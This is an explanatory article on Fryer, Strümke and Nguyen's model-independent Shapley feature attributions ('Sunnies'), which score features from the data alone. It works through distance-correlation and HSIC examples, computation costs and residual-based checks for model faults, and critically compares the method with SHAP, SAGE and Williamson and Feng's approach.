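# Model-independent Shapley feature attributions: the work of Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen

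## What does it mean to explain the data instead of a model?

Feature attribution methods in statistics and machine learning score how much each input variable in a data set matters to an outcome. The input variables, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, are called features, and the observed outcome, such as how long the patient lived, is called a label. Most of these methods start from a trained model that predicts the label from the features. In 2021 Daniel Fryer, Inga Strümke and Hien Nguyen published a method that starts from the data alone. They named its scores Sunnies, short for "Shapley values that uncover non-linear dependencies".

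The case for doing without a model begins with an ambiguity in the sentence "blood pressure is important". It may mean that blood pressure carries information about patients' survival, whatever tool is used to study them, or that a particular model's predictions change when someone changes the blood pressure entry. One can be true without the other. If two features track each other closely, one model may rely on the first and ignore the second, while another, equally accurate model does the reverse for the same patients.

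People in high-stakes settings rely on such statements, but *Model independent feature attributions* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) points out that it is often unclear whether a statement describes the model or the data-generating process, meaning the real or simulated mechanism that produces the features and labels. The 2020 preprint of the same work was titled *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* Both kinds of explanation are useful. A bank that has to justify turning down an applicant needs to know what its model did with that application, while a hospital deciding which measurements to collect in future needs to know about patients.

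At the time, Fryer worked at the University of Queensland, Nguyen at La Trobe University in Melbourne and Strümke at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo. Strümke has a doctorate in particle physics, and her publisher's author page lists her as an associate professor at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (SAP Press, *Inga Strümke*). She is a well-known public commentator on AI in Norway, and in October 2026 she won the Akademikerprisen for helping people think critically about the technology (Rognsvåg 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*).

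Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen wrote three papers together. The first, *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020), is limited to linear models. The Sunnies paper followed in *PeerJ Computer Science* in May 2021. *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, which is more sceptical, appeared in *IEEE Access* later that year.

### The Shapley value

All three papers use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the earnings are replaced by a value function $C$ (called the characteristic function in the papers), which assigns a number to every subset $S$ of the features. That number could be the accuracy of a model that sees only those features, or the strength of the statistical dependence between those features and the label. The formula works with any such function, so two Shapley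 values for the same feature can mean quite different things.

When a feature $v$ joins a subset $S$ that lacks it, the value changes by $C(S\cup\{v\})-C(S)$. This is the feature's marginal contribution to that subset, and it usually depends on which features are already there. The Shapley value averages the marginal contributions in two steps, first over all subsets of a given size $k$ and then over the sizes. With $d$ features in total,

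$$\bar C_k(v)=\binom{d-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k,\;v\notin S}\big[C(S\cup\{v\})-C(S)\big],\qquad \phi_v(C)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\bar C_k(v).$$

We can also calculate the Shapley value of feature $v$ by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the set's value rises when $v$ is added.

Suppose the features are age and blood pressure, and $C$ is the share of the variation in survival that a subset of them explains. In this invented example, age alone explains 0.30, blood pressure alone 0.20, and the pair 0.40. The pair explains less than 0.50 because older people tend to have higher blood pressure, so the two features explain some of the same variation. Age contributes 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Blood pressure contributes 0.20 when it comes first and 0.40 − 0.30 =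 0.10 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

Shapley's reason for preferring this average to any other was a proof that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call the four "very compelling":

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features. In the example, 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40.
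- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset scores zero. A column of coin flips, unrelated to anything else in the data, would be one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them get the same score. Had blood pressure alone also explained 0.30, each feature would have received 0.20.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, a feature's score under it is the sum of its scores under the two.

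The axioms settle how to divide the total. They place no restriction on what the total measures, and so they cannot decide between explaining the data and explaining a model. (Whether they are even the right axioms for choosing which features to keep is a question that the trio raise in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), the preprint of their third paper.)

### Within a model, between models, or neither

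*Model independent feature attributions* sorts the existing Shapley methods by how much they depend on a model.

Within-model scores describe how one trained model responds to its inputs. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP explains individual predictions by dividing up the difference between the model's output for one patient, for example, and its average output. A trained model normally needs all its inputs, so these methods have to simulate a missing feature, for instance by substituting an expected value. SAGE, which Ian Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides up the amount by which the features reduce the model's loss (its total error) over a whole data set. Such scores can help explain a particular credit decision or detect discrimination by an algorithm.

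Between-model scores are based on a class of models rather than a single trained model. To measure what a feature contributes to a subset of features, one fits a model from that class with the feature and another without it, then compares their performance. Shapley regression values, which Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin proposed in 2001, do this with linear regression, so they still depend on that choice of model class.

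Sunnies are the remaining, model-independent category. Their value function is a measure of dependence between features and label, such as distance correlation or the kernel-based HSIC, that also captures non-linear relations. Computing it requires no fitting. Like SAGE and the regression scores, and unlike SHAP, Sunnies give each feature one number for the whole data set.

People routinely describe SHAP as model-agnostic, which is correct in the sense that it can take any trained model as its input. It is still model-dependent, because it needs a model and its scores change if the model changes, even when the data stay the same. One of the referees of the Sunnies paper raised a practical problem with this in PeerJ's published *Review History*. If features matter only in combination, SHAP will credit them correctly only when the model has learned the combination, and many kinds of model learn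 combinations poorly.

### The starting point: sharing out R²

The trio's 2020 paper on confidence intervals is a between-model method by their own classification. Its value function is $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the label that a linear regression explains. For a subset $S$ of features,

$$R^2(S)=1-\frac{|\mathrm{Cor}(Y,X_S)|}{|\mathrm{Cor}(X_S)|},$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X_S$ the features in the subset, Cor a matrix of correlations and the bars its determinant. With a single feature this reduces to the square of its correlation with the label. Dividing $R^2$ by the Shapley formula was an old idea by then; Owen and Prieur trace it to a book by Lindeman and colleagues from 1980.

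Scores computed from a finite sample have some error. Earlier work estimated that error with the bootstrap, which recomputes everything on hundreds or thousands of resampled copies of the data. Fryer and colleagues derived a formula that takes less computation. It starts from the fact that sample correlations are approximately normal in large samples, with known variances and covariances. They used this to derive the approximate distribution of the determinants, then of $R^2$, and then of the Shapley values, which are also approximately normal. A 95% interval is therefore the estimated score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the same result gives a test of whether two features' scores differ.

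They checked the intervals in three simulation studies, each with three features, seven correlation strengths from 0 to 0.99, and sample sizes from 5 to 2,000. For every combination they drew 1,000 samples and counted how often the interval contained the true Shapley value. The published version of *Shapley Value Confidence Intervals for Attributing Variance Explained* reports estimated coverage of 0.85 or more across all the studies, while the preprint gives that figure for samples of ten or more.

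A minimum coverage of 0.85 is respectable for very small samples, but it means that a nominal 95% interval misses the true value 15 times in 100 instead of 5. Coverage was higher in many settings. The formula generally had better coverage than the bootstrap in samples of up to 50, but the bootstrap did better in some larger samples. When the features and the label were uncorrelated, the bootstrap intervals in two of the studies almost never contained the true score of zero. This is probably because an estimated share of $R^2$ can't be negative and is practically never exactly zero, so an interval built from resampled estimates lies just above zero.

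The derivation assumes that the data follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution, or something close to it. A larger gap in the evidence is that the simulated data in all three studies met this assumption, so the 0.85 is little guide to results on skewed data or other data that don't meet it.

In the paper's worked example, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen used 5,110 house sales in Melbourne from February and March of 2019 and 2020, after transforming the data to bring it closer to the assumption. They fitted the same linear model, with six features, to four groups of sales: near the city centre and far from it, in each year. $R^2$ hardly varied, at 0.37 in three groups and 0.39 in the fourth, but its division among the features did. For houses more than 25 km out, the share credited to distance from the centre rose from 0.03 in 2019 (interval 0.02 to 0.05) to 0.10 in 2020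 (0.06 to 0.12). For houses closer in, it stayed at about 0.2. They call the exercise exploratory and offer no firm explanation, but it shows that dividing $R^2$ among features can reveal differences that the total hides.

All of this holds only for linear relations. A feature can determine the label completely and still receive no attribution from $R^2$ if the label is high at both high and low values of the feature and lower in between. The published paper ends with plans to study Shapley values that uncover non-linear dependencies, and confidence intervals for them.

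### Was Sunnies the only model-independent method?

The preprint claims "the first instance of what we call model-independent Shapley values". The journal version says that Sunnies is, to the best of its authors' knowledge, the only Shapley-based importance method in this category. How far these claims are true depends on what "model-independent" means, and two earlier works raise doubts about them.

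Variance-based Shapley values, which Eunhye Song and colleagues named Shapley effects in 2016, look a good deal like explanations of the data. Owen and Prieur take a function $f$ of several random inputs and define the value of a subset $u$ as $\mathrm{var}(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_u])$. This is how much of the variation in the output the best possible rule, linear or not, could predict from those inputs alone. Suppose that $f$ returns its first input and ignores a second, which has correlation $\rho$ with the first. If both are normal with variance 1, the second input scores $\rho^2/2$ and the first $1-\rho^2/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the input that $f$ never uses scores 0.32, which is sensible as an account of where the information lies but would be strange as an account of how $f$ works.

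The PeerJ paper cites Owen and Prieur and classifies their method as a between-model score. That category fits only loosely, because their definition involves no refitting. The definition does involve a given function, typically a computer simulation whose inputs the user controls, and a hospital has no such function for its patients.

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) is harder to set aside because it draws nearly the same distinction and appeared as a preprint in June 2020, four months before Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen submitted to PeerJ. Williamson and Feng distinguish algorithmic importance, which describes a feature's role in a fitted model and changes from one model to another, from population importance, which describes the feature's predictive value in the population itself. To measure population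 importance, they apply the Shapley formula to a value function that gives each subset of features the best predictive performance achievable by any function of those features, within a practically unrestricted class. The resulting quantity is a property of the data-generating process, and its definition does not depend on a particular model or parametric assumption.

Williamson and Feng use models to estimate their Shapley scores. They draw a random collection of subsets of the features, fit a prediction model to each, measure how well each model predicts, and solve a least-squares problem for the scores. Their confidence intervals are valid only if the fitted models approach the best possible predictor fast enough as the amount of data grows. When they applied the method to predicting deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar scores, as one would hope if the scores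 describe the patients rather than the models.

The claim that Sunnies are the only model-independent method is too strong if "model-independent" means that a score can be defined without reference to a model, because Williamson and Feng already had such a score. The claim is more defensible if the term means that no one fits a model at any stage, and in that sense Sunnies did add something new. Sunnies also measure general dependence rather than variance explained. Variance explained depends only on how the label's average changes with the features, while a general measure of dependence also detects a feature that makes the label more variable without changing its average.

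Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen claimed that their dependence measures require no assumptions about the data-generating process. In a first-round report, one of the PeerJ referees objected that people often call sufficiently complex models, such as gradient-boosted trees and deep networks, non-parametric too. This leaves it unclear why a distance correlation should count as assumption-free when a large tree ensemble does not. The referee doubted that any method handles every kind of dependence well, and asked for a list of pros and cons in place of an "overly broad claim". The referee suggested that the dependence measures have the advantage of being guaranteed, at least in principle, to detect any dependence, while model-based scores might be better at measuring how strong a relation is.

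The referee still liked the paper, and accepted in the second-round report that the revisions had dealt with almost all the concerns. The published text still includes the claim that "no assumptions are made" about the data-generating process. That is defensible if it refers only to how the measures are defined. But a user with a finite sample has to make choices with Sunnies too, such as which dependence measure to use, and different measures can rank the same features differently. HSIC also requires the user to choose a kernel, a formula for how similar two patients are.

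## How are the scores computed, and what do they reveal about non-linear dependence?

The basic score in *Model independent feature attributions* is attributed dependence on labels, or ADL. To compute it, the user picks a measure of dependence, uses it to measure the dependence between the label and every subset of the features, and puts the results into the Shapley formula, which averages each feature's marginal contributions. If the features are age and blood pressure, there are four subsets: age alone, blood pressure alone, the pair, and the empty set, which is assigned a value of zero.

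Only the choice of dependence measure is new. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen try distance correlation, an affine-invariant version of it, and HSIC. Their code repository, *Shapley values that uncover nonlinear dependencies*, includes a function that accepts any data set and any such measure.

### Distance correlation and HSIC

Gábor Székely, Maria Rizzo and Nail Bakirov introduced distance correlation in 2007. It compares pairs of observations, such as patients, and is large when pairs that differ a lot in their features also tend to differ a lot in the label.

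The calculation starts with the distance between every two patients $i$ and $j$, once for the label and once for the features in the subset $S$. Call these distances $B_{ij}$. The next step, double centring, subtracts the average of row $i$ and the average of column $j$, and adds back the overall average:

$$A_{ij}=B_{ij}-\bar B_{i\cdot}-\bar B_{\cdot j}+\bar B_{\cdot\cdot}$$

A positive $A_{ij}$ means that two patients are further apart than their average distances from everyone else would suggest. Multiplying the centred label distances by the centred feature distances and adding up gives the squared distance covariance. Dividing by the same quantity for the label with itself and the features with themselves puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

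$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(y,X_S)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(y)\,A_{ij}(X_S),\qquad \mathrm{dCor}^2(y,X_S)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(y,X_S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(y,y)\;\mathrm{dCov}^2(X_S,X_S)}}.$$

In the population, as opposed to a sample, distance correlation is zero only if the label and the features are independent.

When a subset has several features, their units affect the distances. If one column holds income in dollars and another holds age in years, income will dominate. The affine-invariant version avoids this by first multiplying the data by $S_X^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix, and rescaling the label in the same way, so that changing the units doesn't affect the score.

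HSIC, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses similarities instead of distances. The Sunnies paper measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The user has to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how fast it falls. If $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of patients $i$ and $j$ in their features and $\ell_{ij}$ their similarity in the label, then

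$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\ell_{ij}+\frac{1}{n^4}\sum_{i,j,q,r}k_{ij}\ell_{qr}-\frac{2}{n^3}\sum_{i,j,q}k_{ij}\ell_{iq}.$$

The first term is high when similar patients have similar outcomes. The other two terms remove the part that would be there even if features and outcomes were unrelated.

### A relation that R² misses

The paper's first example has five independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a label that is a weighted sum of their squares:

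$$Y=0X_1^2+2X_2^2+4X_3^2+6X_4^2+8X_5^2.$$

The label $Y$ is just as high at $X_4=-0.8$ as at $X_4=0.8$, so its correlation with $X_4$ is exactly zero. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen simulated 10,000 observations and fitted straight lines to 100 random samples of 1,000. They estimated an $R^2$ of 0.0043, with a bootstrap interval from 0.001 to 0.013. But by direct calculation, the $X_4$ term accounts for 30% of the variance in $Y$.

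Shapley values based on $R^2$ miss the dependence here because $R^2$ itself misses it, while those based on the non-linear measures detect it. An analyst who knew the formula could square the features first, and $R^2$ would then work perfectly. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argue that, except in the simplest cases, nobody knows how to find the right transformation from the data.

This example gives good reason to use distance correlation and HSIC, but little reason to combine them with Shapley values. Each feature with a non-zero weight is individually dependent on the label, so an analyst could just compute each feature's distance correlation with the label.

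### XOR by hand

Measures that assess one feature at a time fail completely on the second example. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and the label $Y$ is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. $Y$ is independent of each flip on its own, even though the two flips together determine it.

The distance correlation for the pair is easy to work out by hand because there are only four equally likely cases. From an observation with flips (0, 0), the average distance to the four cases is $(0+1+1+\sqrt2)/4=0.854$ for the feature pairs and 0.5 for the labels. These averages are the same for every case, so double centring just subtracts them from the distances.

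| Compared with | Feature distance | Centred | Label distance | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.854 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.427 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.146 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.073 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.146 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.073 |
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | 0.561 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.280 |

The products average 0.073, and the other three starting points give the same average. The mean squared centred distances are 0.271 for the features and 0.25 for the label, so the squared distance correlation is $0.073/\sqrt{0.271\times0.25}=0.281$, and its square root is 0.530. Each feature contributes 0 when it comes first and the whole amount when it comes second, so each gets half.

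The paper reports a score of 0.265 for each of the two features, from a sample of 10,000. This is half of 0.530, which seems to be the unsquared distance correlation. The paper defines its value function as the squared distance correlation, which would give each feature 0.141. The two features tie either way, but anyone who follows the written definition will get different numbers.

The HSIC scores, 0.16 per feature, are harder to reproduce. For this example, HSIC equals $\left(\tfrac{1-a}{2}\right)^2\tfrac{1-b}{2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the kernel similarities between two different values of a feature and of the label, respectively. This is below 1/8 for any bandwidth, yet the reported scores add up to 0.32. Rescaling would explain the gap. Dividing HSIC by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(y,y)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)}$, as in a correlation, and using the kernel $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$ gives a total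 of 0.311, or 0.155 per feature, which is close to the reported figure. The paper's definition of HSIC doesn't include this division, so this explanation is only a guess.

Every measure that scores features one at a time gave both XOR features 0, and so did models fitted to a single feature with XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees. An XGBoost classifier with both features predicted the label perfectly, but its built-in importance score gave one feature 1 and the other 0. That score measures how much accuracy improves at the splits that use a feature. The first split in an XOR tree doesn't improve accuracy, so the feature used in the second split receives the entire score.

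SHAP gave both features 3.19, which is on the scale of the model's output and so can't be compared with 0.265. The original submission had no SHAP result. A PeerJ referee objected that the submission seemed to attribute a flaw in XGBoost's own score to model-based explanations in general, and pointed out that SHAP's documentation uses XOR to show that SHAP handles it correctly. The XOR example is therefore evidence for Shapley values over one-at-a-time measures. It also shows that Sunnies can reach the same answer as SHAP without a model, but not that they are more accurate.

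### Noise can get a negative score

Under variance explained, a column of coin flips unrelated to anything else scores zero, because it is a null player. Under distance correlation it isn't one. Suppose that $Y$ is simply equal to $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an independent coin flip. The unsquared distance correlation with $Y$ is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. For the pair, the same calculation as above gives 0.824. The noise in $X_2$ changes the distances between observations without changing the labels, so the match between the two sets of distances gets worse. The scores are

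$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(1+0.824)=0.912,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,\big(0+(0.824-1)\big)=-0.088.$$

With the squared version, $X_2$ scores even lower, at −0.161. The Shapley formula still satisfies its axioms, but the null-player axiom applies only to features that never change the value function, and here adding noise lowers it.

A short derivation shows that HSIC has the same problem in general. If a feature is independent of the label and all the other features, adding it multiplies the population HSIC by the average similarity of two random draws of that feature. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, this average is below 1 for any feature that varies, so noise never makes a positive contribution. For coin flips and the kernel $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$, the factor is 0.684, and adding ten columns of coin flips would leave about 2% of the original HSIC to divide among the features.

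Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, saw something similar with a related kernel measure of how much two distributions differ. They generated two samples with 20 variables, ten of which had the same distribution in both. Those ten consistently got negative scores, which the researchers find intuitive because the variables reduce the overall difference. This interpretation is reasonable, provided users know that irrelevant variables get negative scores instead of zero.

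This may also help explain an observation from the peer review. One referee noticed that $X_1$, which has zero weight in the quadratic example, did not appear at zero in the plot of the scores, and suspected that the normalisation was the cause. Normalisation may well be part of the reason, but the raw score need not be zero either.

A more serious consequence is that a feature that carries information can score zero. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ again, but let $X_2$ agree with $X_1$ more often than chance. $X_2$ scores 0.5 if the two always agree and −0.088 if they agree half the time. By calculation, the score crosses zero when they agree about 58% of the time. At that point, $X_2$ alone has a distance correlation of 0.17 with the label, but adding it to $X_1$ lowers the total by 0.17.

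The guarantee that distance correlation detects any dependence does not carry over to the individual scores, as the published paper notes. The scores add up to the distance correlation of the full feature set, so any dependence must show up in their sum, but a single score is not itself a distance correlation. A user who drops every feature with a score near zero may therefore drop a useful one.

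### What the averaging hides

One PeerJ referee asked why anyone should average the marginal contributions. An analyst with only a few features can read the dependence measure for each subset directly. With many features, the calculation is too slow unless they fall into small separate blocks, and then the analyst can read the measures for the subsets within each block. The referee thought that averaging discards the most useful information, which is which subset carried the dependence, and called averaging "counterproductive" for discovering causes.

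The loss is easy to see if we compare XOR with a plain sum of the same two coin flips:

| Label | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Pair | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1+X_2$ | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.428 |
| XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.530 | 0.265 |

These are unsquared distance correlations, calculated directly. The first three columns show that one relation depends on the features separately and the other only on their combination. The scores are tied in both cases, and once they are normalised to add up to 1, the two relations look identical.

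The paper's answer is that people can't take in long lists. Five features have 80 marginal contributions, and ADL reduces them to five numbers that fit in a simple chart. The referee accepted in the second round that the five numbers are much easier to look at, and suggested going back to the individual contributions after a quick first look. This seems the right way to use the scores, and it takes no extra computation, because the computer has already calculated the value for every subset. The published paper leaves the question of how to display the individual contributions for future work.

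The table also shows that distance correlation favours linear relations. The two flips determine the label completely in both rows, but the sum scores 0.856 and XOR only 0.530. Distance correlation reaches 1 only when the label is a linear function of the features and has the same number of dimensions as they do, so even the sum falls short. The other PeerJ referee warned that a weak linear relation could outscore a strong non-linear one. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen accept that the bias exists but attribute it to distance correlation rather than to Sunnies itself, since users can substitute another measure, such as one based on mutual information. That is true, but they did not compare the strengths and weaknesses of the measures, so users have little guidance in choosing one.

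### The cost of exact scores

With $d$ features, each feature can join $2^{d-1}$ subsets of the others, which makes $d\cdot2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions. Each extra feature more than doubles that number, and computing each distance correlation involves all pairs of observations.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen suggest using prior knowledge to split the features into independent blocks. Fifteen features in three blocks of five need 240 marginal contributions, which they compare with 32,768 for all fifteen together. But 32,768 is the number of subsets, $2^{15}$. Without blocks there are 245,760 marginal contributions, so the saving is larger than they say.

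The two coin flips in the XOR example are independent, so they qualify as separate blocks, but both then score zero. The blocks must therefore also not interact in their effect on the label. Even without interaction, using separate blocks can change the scores. For the plain sum, each feature scores 0.669 in separate blocks instead of 0.428.

Another option is to sample only some of the subsets. The paper cites a general sampling algorithm from 2016 and says that the fast methods for SHAP don't transfer to Sunnies. Sampling can still require many subsets. When Mohammadi and colleagues used it to explain a kernel-based prediction model with ten features, 200 subsets were enough for a relative error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was still above 1 after 10,000 subsets and approached 0.05 only at 100,000.

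Their own algorithm avoids both sampling and the full enumeration, and it works for HSIC. It relies on the fact that a Gaussian kernel for several features is the product of the kernels for each feature. Dropping a feature from a subset then means replacing its factor with 1. Let $K_j$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of observations on feature $j$. When feature 1 joins a subset $S$, the similarity table changes by

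$$K_1\odot K_S-K_S=(K_1-1)\odot K_S,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $K_1-1$ is the same for every subset, so it can come out of the Shapley average. With three features, what remains is

$$(K_1-1)\odot\Big[\tfrac13+\tfrac16(K_2+K_3)+\tfrac13\,K_2\odot K_3\Big].$$

Multiplying this by the centred similarities of the labels, adding up the entries and dividing by $(n-1)^2$ gives the exact score of feature 1.

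The bracket contains a sum of products for each subset size, which the algorithm computes without listing the subsets. It adds one feature at a time. The new sum for size $q$ is the old sum for size $q$ plus the new feature's table times the old sum for size $q-1$. The algorithm makes one pass forwards from the first feature and one backwards from the last. To leave out feature $j$, it combines the forward sums up to $j-1$ with the backward sums from $j+1$, so most of the computation is shared across features.

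For a prediction model trained on $n$ observations, the computation time grows with $d^2n$. HSIC uses $n\times n$ tables of similarities, so the same reasoning gives $d^2n^2$, which still grows far more slowly with $d$ than $2^d$ does. In tests on prediction models, brute force could process at most 20 features in 20 seconds, while the new algorithm processed 1,000 in under three seconds.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tried the HSIC scores for choosing features. On seven data sets, they trained a model on the top 20% of features as ranked by each of six methods. The HSIC scores gave the lowest error on three of the four regression problems and tied for the best accuracy on one of the three classification problems. Although the HSIC scores were exact, ranking features by mutual information did better on the other three data sets, and on one of these its error was 0.196, against 0.999 for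 the HSIC scores.

The algorithm works only with product kernels. It does not work with distance correlation, because the distance between two patients is not a product over features and the denominator changes with every subset. The denominator of an HSIC rescaled like a correlation also changes with every subset. Users of distance correlation, the measure the Sunnies paper concentrates on, still have to enumerate or sample the subsets.

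## Can the scores show what a trained model has got wrong?

The ADL calculation works with any column of numbers in place of the label, including a trained model's predictions or its residuals, which are the labels minus the predictions. Attributed dependence on predictions (ADP) measures how strongly the predictions depend on the features and divides the total among the features. Attributed dependence on residuals (ADR) does the same for the residuals. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work for any kind of model.

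*Model independent feature attributions* uses these scores to look for faults in two ways. The first is to check that the model's predictions depend on each feature about as much as the labels do:

$$|\mathrm{ADP}_v-\mathrm{ADL}_v|<\delta\quad\text{for every feature }v.$$

The paper gives no method for choosing the tolerance $\delta$. In practice, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen check whether the bootstrap intervals of the two scores overlap. They also check that no feature stands out in ADR, because the residuals of a good model should contain only noise. They tried both checks in two simulations and on one medical data set, using distance correlation each time.

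### A relation that changes over time

The first simulation concerns concept drift, which is a change in the data-generating process after someone has trained a model. There are 50 independent features, and the label at time $t$ is

$$Y=X_1+X_2+\Big(1+\frac{t}{10}\Big)X_3+\Big(1-\frac{t}{10}\Big)X_4+\sum_{i=5}^{50}X_i.$$

The first four features have a variance of 4 and the rest a variance of 0.05. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen trained an XGBoost model at time 0, when all the weights were 1. By time 10 the weight of $X_3$ had risen to 2 and that of $X_4$ had fallen to 0. They computed scores for the first four features only, from samples of 1,000.

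ADL rose for $X_3$ and fell for $X_4$ from early on, and both features soon stood out in ADR. $X_3$ had the higher ADR, which the paper takes as a sign that its drift did more damage. But the two weights change by the same amount, so if the model had learned the original relation exactly, its residual would be $\tfrac{t}{10}(X_3-X_4)$ and the two features would have equal ADR. The difference probably comes from XGBoost, because boosted trees tend to underestimate extreme values. If the model had learned weights of 0.9 instead of 1, its error at time 5 would be 0.6 per unit of $X_3$ and only 0.4 per unit of $X_4$.

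The formula also contains no random noise, which makes early detection easier. Distance correlation does not depend on scale, so a residual of $0.1(X_3-X_4)$ has the same ADR as one ten times larger. ADR therefore measures how systematic the errors are, not how large. The paper recommends plotting the residuals to see whether the errors are large enough to matter.

One PeerJ referee remarked, correctly, that ordinary correlations would have been enough here. By calculation, the correlation with the label rises from 0.47 to 0.78 for $X_3$ and falls from 0.47 to 0 for $X_4$. The other referee objected that the original submission omitted an existing solution. Lundberg and colleagues had already used SHAP to explain a tree model's loss instead of its predictions, and to monitor a model under drift. The referee found it hard to justify publishing the experiment without a comparison with that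 method, although Sunnies did not have to perform better.

The revised paper added SAGE and "SHAPloss", the average SHAP values of the logarithm of the loss. It set the other 46 features to zero to make SAGE feasible. Although both methods explain a model's error, their results resembled ADL rather than ADR. The referee found it "very counterintuitive" that a drifting feature could reduce the loss, let alone by more than a stable one, and suggested trying a linear model in case the result was due to the trees.

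A short calculation shows that the trees aren't needed to produce this result. Suppose that the model has learned the original weights exactly. Because the features are independent, a feature's SAGE value is the squared error when the model lacks it minus the squared error when the model has it. At time 10 these are:

| Feature | True weight | Error without it | Error with it | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
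| $X_1$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At time 0 every feature scored 4. The value for $X_3$ triples because ignoring it now adds so much error that even using it with half the correct weight reduces the error a lot. SAGE follows the true weights, as ADL does, whereas ADR reflects the "error with it" column, where $X_3$ and $X_4$ tie.

In their March 2021 preprint, Fryer and colleagues explained the resemblance by saying that features with a higher dependence on the label contribute less to the residuals. This is hard to reconcile with their own chart, in which $X_3$ scores high for both the label and the residuals. After the referee's second report, they added a better explanation, that SAGE and SHAPloss do not account for the rise in the model's overall loss. The calculation supports this, since with $X_2$ included the SAGE values add up to 16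 at both times, although the model's error has risen from 0 to 8. An analyst looking only at SAGE might conclude that the model was making better use of $X_3$ than before.

ADR adds something here because it points to the features behind the new errors. But ADR and ADL both need recent labels, which can take years to arrive if the outcome is survival.

### A missing interaction

In the second simulation the process stays the same and the model is wrong from the start. The label is

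$$Y=X_1+X_2+5X_3X_4X_5+\varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are standard normal, $X_4$ and $X_5$ are fair coin flips coded 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. $X_3$ has an effect only when both flips are 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen fitted an ordinary linear model with no interactions. The best such model works out to be $X_1+X_2+1.25X_3$. It applies the same average effect of $X_3$ to everyone, gives the coin flips no weight, and explains about 43% of the variance in the label.

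The scores revealed the fault. ADP was significantly higher than ADL for $X_3$ and significantly lower for $X_4$ and $X_5$, with no significant difference for $X_1$ and $X_2$. ADR was positive for the three interacting features and negative for the other two, which can happen when a feature only adds noise to the distances. Adding the interaction to the model removed the significant differences between ADL and ADP, and those in ADR.

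The published write-up is confusing in places. According to the captions, the charts compare ADL between the training and test sets, but according to the text, they compare ADL with ADP. The text must be right, because ADL does not depend on the model, so adding the interaction could not have changed it. One sentence also lists $X_3$ both among the features that the model may represent adequately and among those it gets wrong.

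This example is the best evidence for the method, and the first referee called it "a very clear and essential example". The referee still thought it too small to justify averaging, and the dependence measures for the separate subsets would indeed show that $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ matter as a group. The scores show that the model has got something wrong about all three features, but an analyst still has to guess that it is missing their product.

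### What noisy labels do to the first check

The random error in that simulation accounts for only about 1% of the label's variance. With more random error, the first check can fail even for a perfect model.

Suppose that $Y=X+\text{noise}$, where $X$ and the noise are independent and have equal variance. The best possible model predicts $X$. The $R^2$ between $X$ and the predictions is 1, but between $X$ and the labels it is 0.5, because noise makes up half of the labels' variance. Since $X$ is the only feature, its ADP is 1 and its ADL is 0.5, even though no model could do better. Distance correlation has the same problem. If $X$ and the noise are normal, it is 1 for the predictions and 0.66 for the labels.

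With several features, the gaps can go in both directions. Take the earlier example in which the label equals one coin flip, $X_1$, and a second flip, $X_2$, is irrelevant. Now suppose that a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A model that predicts the correct probabilities has these scores, in unsquared distance correlation:

| Feature | ADL | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.456 | 0.912 |
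| $X_2$ | −0.044 | −0.088 |

ADP is higher than ADL for one feature and lower for the other, much as in the missing-interaction experiment, but this model has nothing wrong with it.

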